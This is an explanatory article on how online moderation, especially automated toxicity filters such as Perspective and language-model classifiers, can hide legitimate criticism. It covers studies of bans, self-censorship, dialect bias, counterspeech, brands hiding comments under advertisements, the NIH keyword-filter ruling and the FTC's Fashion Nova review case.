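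Bots also handle different cases from human moderators. By the paper's counts, about 62% of the bot messages with a known reason concerned account problems, such as a user being too new to post, compared with less than 20% for both kinds of human moderator. The difference between bots and humans persisted within each category of violation and grew with severity, but human moderators may still have dealt with the harder cases in each category. The data also cannot show why people posted less. Some may have been afraid of another removal, while others may have lost interest in the forum.

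### Bans and moves to other sites

In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 communities for promoting hate, an operation known as the Great Ban. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) followed regular members of 15 of the largest closed communities through their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban.

Of 16,540 users, 2,577 (15.6%) posted nothing in the seven months after the ban. In 14 of the 15 communities, those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. Toxicity among those who stayed fell by 6.6% on average, but 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic.

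Cima and colleagues plausibly interpret these increases as resentment, but the study had no comparison group, and the later period included a US presidential election. Some people's toxicity would have risen anyway. A 70% increase can also be small in absolute terms, such as a rise in someone's average score from 0.05 to 0.085. The result does show that a platform that reports only the average can miss large differences between users, and so may miss the people who reacted badly.

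The comments on Reddit cannot show what happened to the people who left. In earlier research, summarised by Cima and colleagues, Horta Ribeiro and others followed members of banned communities to new websites. Activity there was much lower, but some users who moved became more toxic and more radical. A ban may therefore reduce total abuse while leaving a smaller, angrier group in a place with fewer moderators.

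Rizzi and Stalinski (2025), in *Toxic Content and Engagement*, warn that regulation has a similar limit because it can push users towards less regulated sites. Legitimate criticism can move too. If a customer posts a warning about a charger on another site, people there may still read it, but buyers who use only the first site won't see it.

### Self-censorship and the spiral of silence

*Self-censorship* means withholding or softening an opinion to avoid a bad reaction. The *spiral of silence*, a theory by the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, describes how it can spread. People who think they are outnumbered stay quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their view look rarer, which discourages others who share it from speaking up.

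Researchers can't observe posts that people decided not to write, so they have to ask people what they held back. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, first posted in 2025, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) surveyed members of political communities on Reddit. A language model generated contentious topics with two opposing views on each, and active community members checked that the topics were relevant. Participants chose the view they agreed with, estimated whether most of the community shared it, and said how likely they were to post it under their main account.

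The analysis excluded opinions that participants thought the community should not allow, so it measured reluctance to express views they considered acceptable, such as support for or opposition to affirmative action. The final sample contained 439 answers from 58 people in 12 communities.

When participants believed they were in the minority, they were likely to post their view in 27.9% of cases and stayed silent in the other 72.1%. When they thought the majority shared their view, they were likely to post it in about half of cases (the paper gives both 47.2% and 52.8%). Because silence is common even among people who feel supported, the difference of 19 to 25 percentage points measures the effect of feeling outnumbered better than the 72.1% figure does.

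Even so, a gap of this size can distort a discussion. In a hypothetical forum of 100 members, 40 think a charger is dangerous and 60 think it is safe. If 28% of the doubters and 50% of the others speak up, readers see about 11 warnings and 30 reassurances. Doubters are 40% of the members but post only 27% of the visible opinions. Some of the doubters who spoke up may conclude that they are more isolated than they thought, and say nothing next time.

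#### The role of moderation

Zhao and colleagues expected stricter moderation to encourage people to express minority opinions by protecting them from attack. One earlier study supporting this found that people were more willing to join a moderated political forum than an unmoderated one, and another found that people with mental health problems shared more in moderated groups.

The share of submissions that moderators removed ranged from 16.0% in one community to 41.5% in another. Where the removal rate was one standard deviation higher, willingness to post minority views, relative to majority views, was about 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale. The removal rate had no clear relationship with willingness to post majority views.

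This finding is weak evidence that moderation causes silence. With only 12 communities, a few unusual ones could produce the pattern. Communities hostile to dissent may also attract more rule-breaking and so need more removals. The removal rate counted posts that start a discussion, while the survey asked about comments. But the finding counts against the assumption that stricter moderation always makes people with unpopular opinions feel safer.

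Participants were more willing to express minority views in communities whose members they considered diverse. They were also much more willing to upvote someone else's minority view (65.4% of cases) than to post it themselves. Voting on Reddit is anonymous, but it also takes less effort than commenting, so fear may explain only part of the difference.

X provided a separate test of whether anonymity helps when it stopped letting users see who had liked other people's posts. This should have made it safer to like something controversial, but *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found no increase in engagement with such posts. Either concern for their reputation hadn't held people back, or hiding their names didn't reassure them enough. The finding concerns only likes, so people might still feel freer to write critical posts if they could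 do so anonymously.

### Coded vocabulary

Some people change their wording instead of staying silent. They use misspellings, euphemisms or other substitutes that a filter doesn't recognise but their audience does.

Srinivasan and colleagues describe an older study of Instagram, which had stopped showing search results for 17 tags that promoted eating disorders. Members of the community that used these tags invented variants, which they used more often than the originals, and posts with the variants were more harmful. The community was close-knit and had a strong reason to keep in touch, so other restrictions may not provoke the same reaction.

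If abusive users switch to words that the filter misses, the platform's operators may think the threshold is working. Or they may lower it further to catch the new terms, and end up restricting more posts that are harmless.

Criticism written in coded words is harder to find by search. If a customer believes, rightly or wrongly, that a site hides posts containing the word "fire", she may describe her burning charger with a euphemism. Regular readers may understand, but someone who searches for the product's name and "fire" will not find the warning.

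### Guessing whether a post was hidden

Users often have to guess how moderation works. Research that Zhao and colleagues cite found that people often blamed a removal on their unpopular opinions or on the moderators' politics, although the post may simply have broken a rule. Researchers call such explanations *folk theories*.

Secret restrictions make these theories hard to correct. Suppose that a platform hides 2% of posts, that hidden posts never get replies, and that 60% of visible posts don't get any either. An author whose post gets no replies should conclude that the chance it was hidden is

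0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.6) ≈ 3%.

An author who believes that the platform hides 30% of posts would get about 42% from the same calculation. Both authors see the same silence, but only one is likely to blame the platform. If that author then avoids the topic, the platform has suppressed criticism without restricting it.

### When readers see less toxic content

Most moderation hides a post from readers and may also penalize its author. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) studied readers alone in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, without going through the platforms. In 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, who installed a browser extension without knowing its exact purpose.

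For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, it also hid text with a toxicity score above 0.3 from a randomly chosen group of 391 participants. It usually removed a post in less than half a second and closed the gap on the page. The participants' own posts stayed up. The platforms' algorithms received no signal that text was hidden and, as far as the data show, did not adjust to it.

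The extension hid about 7% of the content in participants' browsers and reduced the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. Relative to the control group, participants then changed their behaviour as follows:

| Measure | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (9%) | No significant change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Advertisements per day | −2.3 (27%) | −0.5 (6%) | Not measured |
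| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | Not reported |

The last row suggests that toxicity is contagious. This fits the Facebook result, in which deleting one comment reduced violations by other people in the thread. But a threshold of 0.3 is meant to catch text that only three in ten raters would call toxic, so it probably also hid blunt but legitimate criticism. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the mix of topics barely changed, but people could still have seen fewer critical opinions on each topic.

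The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants could still see toxic posts on their phones. They did not make up for their lower activity by posting more from Twitter's mobile app, but they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on a group of 38 other websites, an increase of 22%, mostly on other social media such as Reddit. A site that reduces toxicity may lose some of its users' time to competitors that don't.

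#### Why the Nextdoor trials found no change

The two trials in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* also hid offensive material from randomly chosen readers, but with the platform's cooperation. The first, in 2022, hid a comment only after someone had reported it. By then many people had already seen it, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. The second, which began in November 2023, used Perspective to score posts as soon as they appeared and hid those that scored 0.7 or more, which reduced views of offensive posts by 95%.

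Neither trial changed how often people visited Nextdoor, how many advertisements they saw, or how much they read or wrote. People did not write fewer offensive posts, either. The trials were large enough to detect very small effects.

The most likely reason the results differ from the browser experiment's is that the Nextdoor filter hid much less. In the second Nextdoor trial, only about 0.06% of the posts the control group viewed were offensive, so removing nearly all of them hardly changed what people saw. The browser extension hid a share roughly 100 times as large. Nextdoor members also use their real names and talk to their neighbours, and may behave differently from heavy Twitter users.

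The trials measured how people responded when posts by others were hidden from them, so they provide little evidence about how people react when their own posts are hidden. The Facebook study addressed that more directly. The trials do bear on the argument that abuse silences people. If offensive posts had been keeping many members quiet, hiding them should have led to more posts and comments, but it did not. The result could be different on a site with far more abuse.

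#### What the platform loses

The browser experiment implies that a site funded by advertising faces a conflict between reducing toxicity and earning money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put the lost revenue at about $440 for all participants over the six weeks. That is a small sum for 742 people, but the same loss per user would matter to a platform with billions of users. The Nextdoor trials suggest that a narrow filter on a site with little abuse may cost nothing, so the conflict probably depends on how much the platform hides.

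*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found a much larger loss in an experiment on TipTop, a platform in India. Users whose feeds had been changed saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform over a month. The change also made content harder to find, so lower toxicity can't explain the whole loss. These users shared a higher proportion of the toxic posts they did see, which partly cancelled the benefit of seeing fewer.

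Less time on a platform does not necessarily mean that users are worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Yet there were signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, though they did not want significantly more to read posts that were merely profane. People can therefore be drawn to arguments they dislike. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept the curiosity finding and the main results on engagement and contagion in a May 2026 revision.

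Advertisers could give platforms a reason to moderate anyway, if they paid less to appear beside abuse. Many complained about appearing beside it after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Twitter's average price for a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Many things affect ad prices, so this is only anecdotal evidence, but it suggests that pressure from advertisers may not last. Even lasting pressure would do little to protect legitimate criticism, because advertisers have no more reason to want their products beside a furious complaint than beside an insult.

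## Why filters mistake criticism for abuse

A furious complaint and a plain insult often contain the same words, and a toxicity classifier such as Perspective usually has only the words as input. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a comment. If a customer swears in the opening lines and explains the fault further down, the explanation may not affect the score.

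### How words become warning signs

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, trained classifiers of a simple type that makes the problem easy to see. Such a classifier learns a weight for each of up to 10,000 words and two-word phrases. Words that appear mostly in comments that people called toxic get high weights. To score a new comment, the classifier adds the weights of its words to a fixed starting value and converts the total *z* into a number between 0 and 1:

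score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose the starting value is −2 and most words have a weight of 0. "I am a tall man" then scores 0.12. If the word "gay" appeared mostly in insults in the training data, it might have a weight of 3, and "I am a gay man" would score 0.73. These weights are invented, but Perspective made this kind of error in Jigsaw's own early tests, where it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

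More advanced classifiers also use word order and the surrounding words, which reduces such errors. *Context Reduces Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection Algorithms* (Dawson, 2020) describes a classifier from the University of Southern California that was less likely to mistake a group's name for hate speech. But if nearly all the training examples that contain a word are abusive, a classifier can do well in tests by reacting to the word alone.

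Critics have ordinary reasons to use words that filters associate with abuse. Someone who objects to an insult may quote it, someone who reports discrimination has to name the group it was aimed at, and someone complaining that their desk caught fire may swear.

### Replies that quote what they oppose

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that a religious group is greedy uses the slander, while someone who writes that the charge comes from medieval stereotypes only mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether software can tell the difference. They collected hateful statements and expert-written replies opposing them, then had several systems classify which texts were hate speech.

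| System | Opposing replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The margins of error are between 5 and 9 percentage points, so the ranking of the two GPT models is uncertain. Perspective made many errors of both kinds, flagging a fifth of the people arguing against hate and letting through more than a third of the hate.

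The error rate depended on which group a reply defended. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies about Jewish people but only 1% of replies about women. Quotation marks also made errors more likely, although they are the clearest sign that a writer is repeating someone else's words. When detecting misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of corrections with quotation marks and 10% of those without. The 25% figure is rough because few corrections contained quotation marks.

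Polite corrections can also be misclassified. Corrections that GPT-4 wrongly classed as misinformation were more likely to contain words like "please" and "correct", while those it classed correctly were more likely to contain "fake" and "lying". Blunt wording makes the writer's position obvious, but it would probably also raise the toxicity score. A site that filters for both toxicity and misinformation may therefore hide gentle corrections as misinformation and harsh ones as toxic.

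### Dialect and reclaimed words

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues at the University of Washington trained two classifiers on tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness. One classifier wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets by African-American authors, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's algorithm for detecting hate speech looks racially biased*. Allen School (2019) reported a rate of 9% for the comparison group. The other classifier's rates were 26% and 5%. Perspective showed a similar bias. People had decided which tweets were inoffensive, so if they also misread African-American dialect, the true error rates were higher.

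MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* describes a post flagged by Gobo, a tool with a rudeness filter built on Perspective. The filter marked the post as "very rude" when it congratulated a friend on her financial success and told her "betta do it sis". The post contained no insult. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that grammar and word choice alone can cause such flags, even if a text never mentions race.

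*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compared texts in African-American English and Standard American English using toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier. The African-American English texts scored 1.8 times as high for toxicity on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Suppose two customers make the same complaint, and the Standard American English version scores 0.45 while the African-American English version scores 0.81. A threshold of 0.8 hides only the African-American English complaint, whereas a threshold of 0.9 hides neither and a threshold of 0.4 hides both. An operator who moves the threshold therefore also changes how unequally the filter treats the two customers, probably without noticing.

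Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group have adopted as terms of pride or friendship, cause a related error. A stranger using one as an insult and a friend using it as a greeting may write exactly the same text, so a classifier that receives only the text must give both the same score. Hartmann and colleagues list reclaimed slurs among the expressions that Perspective flags disproportionately.

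### Accounts of racism

People who describe racist treatment have to mention race and accuse someone of a wrong, and they often repeat what someone said to them. Users have called the resulting suspensions and deletions "Facebooking while Black". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* discusses the phrase in connection with conversations about racism that Facebook blocked in 2019.

A field study of posts from a neighbourhood-based social network tested whether this was a general pattern. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including language models that were new at the time, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. Human users did the same, which limits what a platform can achieve by replacing software with people. It also limits the benefit of training software on users' reports, because a classifier will repeat the mistake if users report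 these posts too often.

The researchers then ran an experiment on how seeing such a post suppressed affects people. Black Americans who only witnessed the suppression thought worse of the community and of their own place in it, so the harm extends to people who never had a post removed.

The researchers also reworded the community guidelines that people read before deciding what to report. With the new wording, people across the political spectrum silenced these accounts less, so the problem came partly from how people understood the rules, not only from hostility to the subject. A platform could give the same wording to a language model, but a result about human readers doesn't show that the model would respond the same way.

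Software might also learn to distinguish an insult from a description of one. Rho (2024) examined how the language of racial microaggressions (everyday slights) differs from the language Black users recall them in. Black workshop participants checked the labels, which matters because both kinds of text can contain the same phrases.

### Abuse without rude words

A filter that relies on rude words also misses abuse without them. A neighbour could write to a family, "I'm sure you would all be happier living among your own kind." The sentence contains no profanity and names no group, but the family will understand what it means. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate like this because recognising it takes background knowledge.

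A strict filter can therefore hide an angry response to this message while leaving the message online. Lowering the threshold may not help. If the polite message scores 0.1 and the response 0.8, any threshold low enough to catch the message will also catch the response.

Filters also score some languages more harshly than others. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Even at 25%, the lowest threshold Meta used in the Palestinian territories, a filter with these scores would have left the Hindi insult online. Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A platform that sets one threshold worldwide will therefore moderate German speakers more strictly than others, and may leave Hindi speakers both freer to complain and less protected from abuse. The Hindi example is only one word, but it illustrates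 why a filter's accuracy in English is a poor guide to its accuracy in other languages.

### Whose judgment the labels record

Classifiers learn from human ratings, so they learn the raters' ideas about what is offensive. Binns and colleagues examined ratings of 100,000 Wikipedia comments from a project that contributed to Perspective. About 56% of the raters were men and 29% were women, with the rest unreported or other. On average, women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did, and they agreed with each other less.

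Binns and colleagues trained separate classifiers on men's and women's ratings. The classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic and 42% of those that women considered toxic. Those trained on women's ratings caught 47% and 43%, respectively. The gap was about the same for both, perhaps because women's ratings varied more and were harder to predict. The experiment shows that a classifier's measured accuracy depends on whose opinion counts as correct, and Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be neutral for this reason. It doesn't support conclusions about gender in general, and they did not draw any.

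The wording of the question also affects how raters label criticism. The Wikipedia raters used a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution" that described a healthy contribution as reasonable, civil or polite. A rude comment containing an important warning did not fit this scale well, so each rater had to decide whether manners or usefulness mattered more. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective's instructions to raters differed from its public definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but raters could apply the label for either reason alone, so a rude comment could count as toxic even if it would not drive anyone away.

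Combining the ratings into one label hides how much raters disagree. According to Stanford HAI, toxicity models that score 0.95 on a standard test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, score at most 0.73 once the test accounts for this disagreement. Perspective's developers did not publish who the raters were, so although outsiders can measure its bias against African-American English, they can't tell whether the bias came from the choice of raters, their instructions or the texts they saw.

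### The same complaint in two tones

Consider two invented comments about a phone charger:

| Angry version | Polite version |
|---|---|
| "Your damn charger set fire to my son's desk and you idiots told me to check the socket. It's the cable end that melts. Get this crap off the shelves." | "Our charger set fire to my son's desk. Customer service told us to check the socket, but it's the cable end that melts. Please withdraw this model." |

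Both commenters report the fire, the company's mistaken advice and the part that failed, and both ask for a recall. If the angry comment scores 0.85 and the polite one 0.15, a threshold of 0.8 hides only the angry one. If every angry complaint also had a polite version with the same facts, the site would lose little information.

Anger is not spread evenly among complaints. Suppose 100 customers complain that their charger ran hot and 20 complain that it caught fire. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second write angrily, a filter that removes every angry complaint and no others leaves 90 about heat and eight about fire. Fires made up 17% of all complaints but only 8% of the visible ones. The charger now looks safer than it is, even though the filter screened only for tone.

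### How much language models help

Perspective will close at the end of 2026, and many platforms are moving to language models. These models can apply a written policy and use information about the author or the conversation if the platform provides it.

Better instructions can help a lot with quotations. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 an explanation of the difference between use and mention, some examples, and a request to reason step by step. The share of opposing replies it wrongly flagged as hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge the risk that people will learn to present their own hatred as a quotation.

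Reclaimed slurs have proved harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models, four models built for moderation, and Perspective on 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur was used in a reclaimed or derogatory way.

Chance and Chang measured how well the systems agreed with the community's majority using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every score was below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions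 to the prompt.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not mention this. The prompt with definitions did mention it, but it helped some models and made others worse. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed use, was designed to check chatbot requests, not social media posts.

Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy for Google's ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed language was allowed. The model's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They interpret this as a general loosening that could let more abuse through, although the drop was about twice as large for the posts the sentence was meant to protect.

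A plausible explanation for the contrast with GPT-4's improvement on quotations is that a reply quoting an insult usually contains evidence that the person replying disagrees with it, whereas evidence that a slur is friendly often lies in who wrote it and to whom. A definition can't supply that information. A platform that has it could include it, but would then have to store or infer its users' race and sexuality.

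The eight language models in this test date from 2024, and much more capable ones have appeared since, but greater capability might not remove a preference that a model learned in training. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes earlier research in which language models expressed fairly positive views of African Americans when asked directly, but judged authors negatively when only their dialect implied their race. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a possible source of such bias in reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. These were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African-American texts, and often favoured the same content in White Mainstream English. Toxicity filters can introduce the same biases earlier, when developers choose the training text.

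The most recent large-scale figures come from Meta, which said in November 2026 that its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. But employees told the Guardian that the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. These employees worked in teams that Meta had cut, so they had reason to be critical, but they also saw the errors up close. Both accounts could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people on average and still handle a small category, such as angry complaints, badly.

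### The case for rules about tone

A site may reasonably ban insults, even if it loses some useful comments, because abuse spreads. In the browser experiment described earlier, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote less toxic ones. A ban on insults also applies to every opinion equally, at least on paper. The angry charger customer can make her full complaint without calling anyone an idiot, and the company's staff, who may have had nothing to do with the fault, don't have to put up with the insult.

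Sites can enforce such a rule without hiding anything. Twitter tried warning users before they posted a reply that its software considered offensive. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) reports that users deleted 9% of these tweets and revised 22%, and that fewer toxic tweets led to fewer toxic replies. A revised complaint can keep its content, but a deleted one may have been either an insult that the user was right to reconsider or a warning that the user gave up on posting. Design workshops held by Warner and colleagues also raised the possibility that some people would compete to trigger Twitter's warnings as a game.

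The evidence that rudeness drives people away is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues point out that hostile posts often attract more replies and shares. But a discussion can keep people who enjoy a fight while losing those who don't, and total activity would not show this. Binns and colleagues suggest choosing which error to avoid based on whether offensive comments or excessive moderation is driving people out. A support group for abuse survivors and a forum for product complaints could sensibly make different choices.

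This defence of tone rules works best for profanity and insults, which a writer can leave out. It is much weaker for the other cues that raise a toxicity score. Someone who reports racial discrimination has to mention race, and someone who opposes a slander may have to repeat it. A person who writes in African-American English could get a lower score by switching to Standard American English, but the rule was supposed to regulate manners, not dialect.

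## What the criticised party loses when criticism is hidden

Complaints can help the people they criticise. A manufacturer that learns its charger catches fire can fix it, and a government that learns a hospital is failing can replace the managers. Customers and voters can use the same information to buy another charger or vote for someone else. When a filter hides a complaint from the public, customers and voters lose this information, and so does the manufacturer or government if nobody there reads the hidden complaints.

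Suppose a manufacturer investigates after five reports of fire, and a quarter of the customers who have a fire post a comment about it. The investigation starts after about 20 fires. If 60% of the comments are angry, as in the earlier example, and a filter hides the angry ones from the company as well as the public, the investigation starts after about 50 fires.

The manufacturer may still want the filter, because hostile comments under an advertisement can reduce sales the same day, while the damage from ignored complaints comes later and is hard to trace.

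### Hiding comments under advertisements

Brands can hide comments under their own social media advertisements. The commenter still sees the comment, so this is a form of shadowbanning by the advertiser. Park and De Freitas (2026), in *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance*, tested whether it improves advertising performance. They studied BrandBastion's software, which automatically hides some comments and replies to others on behalf of brands. BrandBastion was a partner in both field studies and has since promoted the results in a blog post, *Comment Moderation Improves Ad Performance, New Harvard Research Shows*.

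In the first field study, a money-transfer company ran an advertisement on Trustpilot for five months without the software and then for almost five months with it. The share of clicks that led to a completed registration rose from 1.67% to 1.94%, a relative increase of 16%. With millions of clicks, chance can't explain the difference, but other changes between late 2020 and summer 2021 might. Some people in the second period may also have seen the advertisement before.

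The second field study avoided this problem by running identical advertisements at the same time on Facebook and Instagram, with and without the software. Each version cost about $10,000. The version with the software led to 22 purchases and earned 68 cents per dollar spent, compared with 15 purchases and 46 cents for the version without it.

These numbers are too small to show much. If the software had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would happen about one time in three. The two versions differed by only 15 comments (31 against 16), although each reached nearly half a million people. Much larger tests are possible. Donati and Song (2026), in *Social Media Comments*, used Meta's advertising tools to vary which comments a million American Facebook users could see.

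#### Attacks and complaints

Park and De Freitas distinguish harmful comments, such as spam, hate speech and insults aimed at the brand, from constructive complaints about a product. BrandBastion's system is meant to leave complaints visible and reply to them, so the results do not show that hiding legitimate criticism increases sales.

In practice the boundary between abuse and complaints is less clear. The list of comments to hide in the second field study included "brand attacks and critiques". In the first study, the software hid 4,051 of 8,803 comments, or 46%, compared with 10% in the months before. Park and De Freitas did not have the text of these comments and relied on BrandBastion's classification, so they could not check whether any were complaints. A comment that calls the staff "lying morons" and explains how the charger caught fire could be classified as either abuse or a complaint.

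### When buyers can see the hidden comments

The software in the field studies hid comments and also replied to them, so Park and De Freitas ran online experiments to separate the two effects. In the first, 398 Americans, nearly all women, saw an advertisement for a hair dryer from an invented brand. Everyone saw two friendly comments, and some also saw two profane attacks on the brand that contained no useful feedback. Participants then rated how likely they were to click "Shop now", from 1 to 100. The average was 36.9 with the attacks visible and 47.2 with them hidden. Replying to the friendly comments made no clear difference. A repeat with 2,485 people gave averages of 34.1 and 46.9.

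Later experiments tested what happens when people learn about the hiding. In some versions, the platform showed a list of the replies the brand had hidden, much as X does. In others, the brand's profile stated its moderation policy.

| Type of harmful comment | Disclosure | Rating with comments visible | Rating with comments hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the brand | None | 40.6 | 52.6 |
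| Attacks on the brand | Platform lists hidden replies | 45.2 | 37.5 |
| Obscenity unrelated to the brand | None | 49.6 | 55.4 |
| Obscenity unrelated to the brand | Platform lists hidden replies | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Attacks on the brand | Brand states its policy | 48.9 | 56.4 |

When the platform listed the hidden attacks, hiding them reduced interest in the product by almost eight points instead of raising it by 12. Both groups in the second row could read the same attacks, because the list appeared further down the page, so the loss came mainly from people learning that the brand had hidden them. Trust in the brand followed the same pattern, and Park and De Freitas's analysis suggests that the change in trust explains the change in buying intentions. People seem to have concluded that the brand was trying to manipulate their opinion of it.

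That suspicion is less natural when a brand hides obscenity unrelated to its products, since this also spares other readers. Disclosure did not reverse the gain in that case, but it may have removed most of it, as the gain fell from 5.8 points to 1.6. The smaller gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the experiment could not establish whether disclosure had any effect. Park and De Freitas originally predicted that disclosure would weaken the gain here too, and refined their prediction afterwards. The contrast between attacks and obscenity also comes from comparing two separate experiments with participants from different recruitment services.

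The brand's policy statement did little damage. In it, the brand said it hid harmful language because it valued respectful conversation, but it did not show which comments it had hidden. A brand can therefore look open about moderation without giving customers the information that would make them distrust it.

Platforms have little reason to provide that information either. When the platform listed the attacks the brand had hidden, participants also trusted the platform less than when the brand had hidden nothing (40.9 against 51.2). As of January 2026, X had a clearly labelled page of hidden replies, while Instagram and TikTok put the option to view hidden comments at the very bottom of the comments. Facebook did not mark which comments a brand had hidden.

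None of the experiments can show whether buyers were better off, because the hair dryer did not exist and the comments about it could be neither right nor wrong.

### A health agency's keyword filters

A public body can want less criticism on its pages even if it sells nothing. *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak* (2024), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, concerns the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, including experiments on animals. Animal rights activists often objected to these experiments in comments on the NIH's Facebook and Instagram pages.

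NIH's guidelines banned off-topic comments. To enforce them, NIH drew up lists of words, and the platforms automatically hid every comment that contained one. The Facebook list included "animal", "monkey", "mouse", "cruel", "torture" and "PETA", the acronym of the group that sued. The Instagram list included "testing", "hurt", "stop" and "#stopanimaltesting". The platforms usually did not notify the commenters.

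One activist, Madeline Krasno, replied to a picture of a cell infected with the coronavirus. She called for an open conversation about NIH-funded animal testing, which she described as a "waste of life and resources". Her comment contained no insult or profanity, but the filter hid it because of the words "animal" and "testing".

#### Why the court ruled against NIH

The D.C. Circuit accepted that NIH could limit its comment threads to certain subjects. The First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, requires such limits to be reasonable and not to favour one viewpoint. A lower court had found that the filters met both conditions, but the D.C. Circuit found the off-topic rule unreasonable as NIH applied it.

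Many of NIH's posts showed animals or described research on them, so comments about animal testing were often on topic. The court gave the example of a photograph of an anaesthetised zebrafish, where the filter would have hidden the comment "animal testing on zebrafish is cruel". NIH's own lawyer conceded that comments about animal testing were relevant to that post.

NIH had also never defined "off-topic" for the public or for its moderators. The filters applied to every post, whatever its subject, and one listed word would hide even a long, relevant comment. Nobody reviewed hidden comments to restore the relevant ones. The court contrasted this with pornography filters in public libraries, which the Supreme Court had upheld partly because a reader could ask a librarian to unblock a site.

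The judges added that words such as "cruel" and "torture" made the filters much more likely to hide one side of the debate. But they did not decide whether the choice of words was by itself unconstitutional discrimination, because the rule had already failed on other grounds.

NIH defended the filtering by saying that it lacked the staff to check comments by hand and that an "alarming number" were repetitive and off topic. Goldman, in *Government Agencies Can’t Use Dumb Word Filters to Screen Social Media Comments*, agrees that the activists had become a nuisance, but notes that filtering such ordinary words guaranteed countless false positives. The court found no evidence that comments about animal testing had materially disrupted NIH's communication with the public.

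On Instagram, NIH could still have opened the hidden comments and learned what its critics thought, but other readers were less likely to come across them. Someone scrolling through the page would have got the impression that few people objected to the experiments, the kind of distortion the court warned about. The ruling applies to government bodies, and the First Amendment doesn't stop a company from using the same word list on its own page.

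### Rules against hiding bad reviews

In the United States, companies face a narrower restriction, on deception. In January 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought its first case over hidden negative reviews, against the online clothes retailer Fashion Nova. According to the FTC, the retailer used software that posted four- and five-star reviews automatically and held the rest for approval. From late 2015 until November 2019, Fashion Nova approved none of the hundreds of thousands of reviews it held.

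Under such a system, no product can show an average rating below four stars. Suppose a dress gets 50 five-star reviews, 10 four-star reviews and 40 one-star reviews. The true average is 3.3, but the site shows 4.8, so a good dress and a terrible one look almost the same. The company kept all the reviews, so it could still have used them to find faulty products, but its customers could not.

Fashion Nova called the allegations inaccurate and deceptive, as D’Innocenzio (2022) reported in *FTC fines fashion retailer for suppressing negative reviews*. It settled the case for $4.2 million. The final order, which the FTC (2022) announced that March, also required it to post all reviews of products still on sale, except those that were obscene, sexually explicit, racist, unlawful or unrelated. In January 2025, the FTC (2025) announced it was sending nearly $2.4 million to customers.

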